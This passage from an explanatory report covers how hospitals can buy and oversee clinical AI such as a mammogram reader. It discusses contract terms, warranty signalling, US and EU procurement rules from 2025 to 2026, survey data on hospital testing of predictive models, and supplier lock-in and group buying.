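The hospital should also decide in advance when it will stop using the program, for instance if misses reach a set number or the supplier stops supporting its scanners. By then it may have fewer radiologists, so it needs a plan for reading scans without the program. It should keep the logs, because a patient may later ask why nobody found her cancer. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire models.

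### What each contract term does

Most of this depends on rights that the hospital has to secure in the contract.

| Term | What the hospital gets | Effect on the supplier | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Money back if the program misses a stated target | Selling a bad program becomes expensive | The target is vague or hard to measure |
| Indemnity | The supplier pays if an injured patient sues | Preventing harm saves it money | The cap is low, or the supplier goes bankrupt |
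| Audit and log access | Records of outputs, versions and the supplier's own checks | Skipping promised checks becomes risky | Nobody at the hospital reads the records |
| Notice of updates | Time to rerun tests before a new version goes live | It has to find out what each update changed | The notice says only "improved performance" |
| Incident reporting | News of failures at other hospitals | It can't treat each complaint as a one-off | It stops looking for failures |
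| Right to suspend | The hospital can stop using and paying for the program | It loses income until it fixes the problem | The hospital can no longer work without the program |

An indemnity can also make the hospital less careful, since someone else pays for its mistakes. Suppliers therefore often limit the indemnity to uses that follow the manual, which is reasonable if the manual describes how busy radiologists work.

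The price formula also creates incentives. WISeR, a US pilot in six states, uses AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, should approve certain treatments in advance. Its suppliers earn part of their pay from the money saved by denials. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and that the figure rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians reversed more than half of the cases that the AI had not approved, which shows why a buyer should record how often staff overrule a model. The figures don't prove that the payment formula caused the errors, since the AI may simply pass doubtful cases to people.

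### When a warranty signals quality

A hospital can learn about a program's quality from a supplier's willingness to offer a warranty, even if the supplier never pays out. Suppose good programs find 90 percent of cancers and bad ones 80 percent. The supplier promises to refund $300,000 if its program finds fewer than 170 cancers in a sealed test of 200. A good program has about a 1 percent chance of failing the test, so the promise costs its supplier about $3,000 on average, compared with about $290,000 for a bad program, which has about a 96 percent chance of failing. If the warranty lets a supplier charge $100,000 more, only suppliers of good programs gain by offering it.

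A refund promise no longer signals quality if the refund depends on an event that is rarely discovered. Suppose the supplier pays only if a court finds that the program missed a cancer, and courts find this for one in 1,000 good programs and one in 500 bad ones. The expected costs are then $300 and $600, so every supplier can afford to make the promise. A warranty that the program will "perform substantially as documented" has the same weakness if the documents contain no numbers.

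A supplier that expects to be out of business before the test can also promise anything, so its warranty means little unless it has put the money aside or bought insurance. A small company with a good program may refuse to offer a warranty because a single unlucky result would ruin it, so the lack of one is weak evidence of poor quality. If the law requires the same warranty from everyone, buyers can no longer use it to tell good suppliers from bad ones, but it still makes bad programs more expensive to sell.

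### Public rules in late 2026

Governments buy a lot of AI, and other buyers can save work by using the governments' standard contract terms. None of the current rules would provide the hospital's acceptance test.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-22 | In force | AI that federal agencies buy |
| US General Services Administration (GSA) clause | In force since 19 October; formal rulemaking still to come | Language models in GSA contracts |
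| EU model clauses | Voluntary; last updated in March 2025 | AI that public bodies buy |
| US health-record disclosure rule | In force until 28 December, when its repeal takes effect | Predictive tools in certified record software |

The White House budget office issued M-25-22, its guidance on buying AI, in April 2025. OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) says the guidance includes a preference for American AI, duties to manage risk, and interoperability protections that make it easier to change supplier. The law firm PilieroMazza says contracts must also specify who owns the data and intellectual property. If an AI system could seriously affect people's safety or rights, agencies have 365 days to reduce the risks to an acceptable level or stop using it, according to Centre Law Group's *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement*. These rules apply to government-run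 veterans' hospitals but not to private hospitals.

The GSA clause is more specific. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run automated tests of a language model and suspend its use at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with the problem. The supplier has seven days to report a change that materially weakens safeguards or makes outputs worse. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and that the clause overrides the supplier's own terms of service.

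A hospital could copy most of the GSA clause, but the seven-day notice period is too long for a program that reads scans. If the supplier reports a harmful change a week after making it, the hospital will already have used the new version to read about 200 women's mammograms. A medical contract should require notice before the update. The clause also caps what the supplier owes for decommissioning costs if the government ends the contract because of the supplier's failings. The cap is 25 percent of the affected order, so on a $1 million order the supplier pays at most $250,000. The agency pays the rest, which gives the agency a reason to keep a poor system.

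The EU clauses come in a full version for high-risk AI and a light version for other systems. The European Commission describes its *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) as a working document, not an official position. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says private companies are starting to use the clauses as a model too. The EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for medical devices to August 2028, so the clauses could be useful to buyers who want to impose similar duties by contract in the meantime.

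But the clauses are weakest on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, where the hospital most needs help. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the article on these topics "an empty shell". It leaves all the substance to two annexes, one blank and the other nearly so. A single accuracy target for both a mammogram reader and a benefits system would be hard to write, but the annexes could at least have required a sample size, a margin of error and results by subgroup. A buyer with no statistician is unlikely to add these requirements unprompted.

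In the United States, ONC proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria for health-record software. It eventually removed 14 and revised seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still dropped the 31-item model cards for tools such as sepsis alerts. One reason, according to Nonalgorithmic, was that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. A large majority of commenters opposed dropping them, and some pointed out that their real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee the tools. That seems right, since the cards can help those staff even if clinicians don't read them during treatment.

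Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts and ask for them again at every update. A large hospital can probably get them, particularly from suppliers that have already compiled them. Under the old rule, small hospitals got the same information without having to bargain for it.

### How many hospitals test

In a 2024 survey by the federal health-record office, then called ASTP/ONC, 71 percent of US hospitals said they used predictive AI connected to their patient records. The table shows how many of them said they checked the AI.

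| Check | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

These figures probably overstate how much local testing takes place. In the 2023 survey, 80 percent of hospitals with such models said they evaluated accuracy, but Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that only 61 percent tested accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent used their own data to test for bias. Some of the others may have relied on the supplier's results. The survey also didn't record how large the tests were, so a hospital that checked 20 patients counts the same as one that checked 20,000. About half of the hospitals replied in 2024, and those that take AI seriously may have been more likely to reply. The questions covered predictive tools in patient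 records, so the results are little evidence about programs that read scans.

### Weak buyers and lock-in

In 2024, 37 percent of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86 percent of hospitals that belonged to a larger group. Small, rural and independent hospitals that did use it were also less likely to test it on their own patients. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that this gap in technology can lead to unequal care for patients at hospitals serving vulnerable populations. A hospital that can't test a program may be better off waiting than buying an unsuitable one, but by waiting it also misses out on good ones.

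Many hospitals have little choice of supplier. In the ASTP/ONC survey, 80 percent of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their record system. Replacing a record system can take years, so a hospital can't credibly threaten to leave over a poor sepsis alert. The mammogram program can create the same problem on a smaller scale. If switching would cost the hospital $250,000 in new connections, tests and training, the supplier can raise the price or neglect the product until the hospital's losses approach that sum.

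The hospital can reduce this dependence by agreeing renewal prices in advance and requiring the supplier to export logs in a standard format. It should also own its test set. With 200 confirmed cancers on file, it can test a competitor's program in days, which strengthens its position in negotiations with the current supplier.

Buying as a group helps with both problems. Twenty hospitals can share a statistician and a test, and a supplier that would ignore one hospital's request for audits may accept them to win the business of all 20. The hospitals should agree to share results as well as prices. GAO, the US congressional watchdog, found that even the federal agencies it reviewed were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

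Group buying has its own risks. American purchasing groups usually earn fees from the suppliers whose products they sell, which gives them a reason to approve products, much as a certifier has when the developer pays it. If all 20 hospitals choose the same program, a bad update reaches all of them at once. To reduce that risk, the group could approve two programs that have both passed the test, or have two hospitals install each update a month before the rest.
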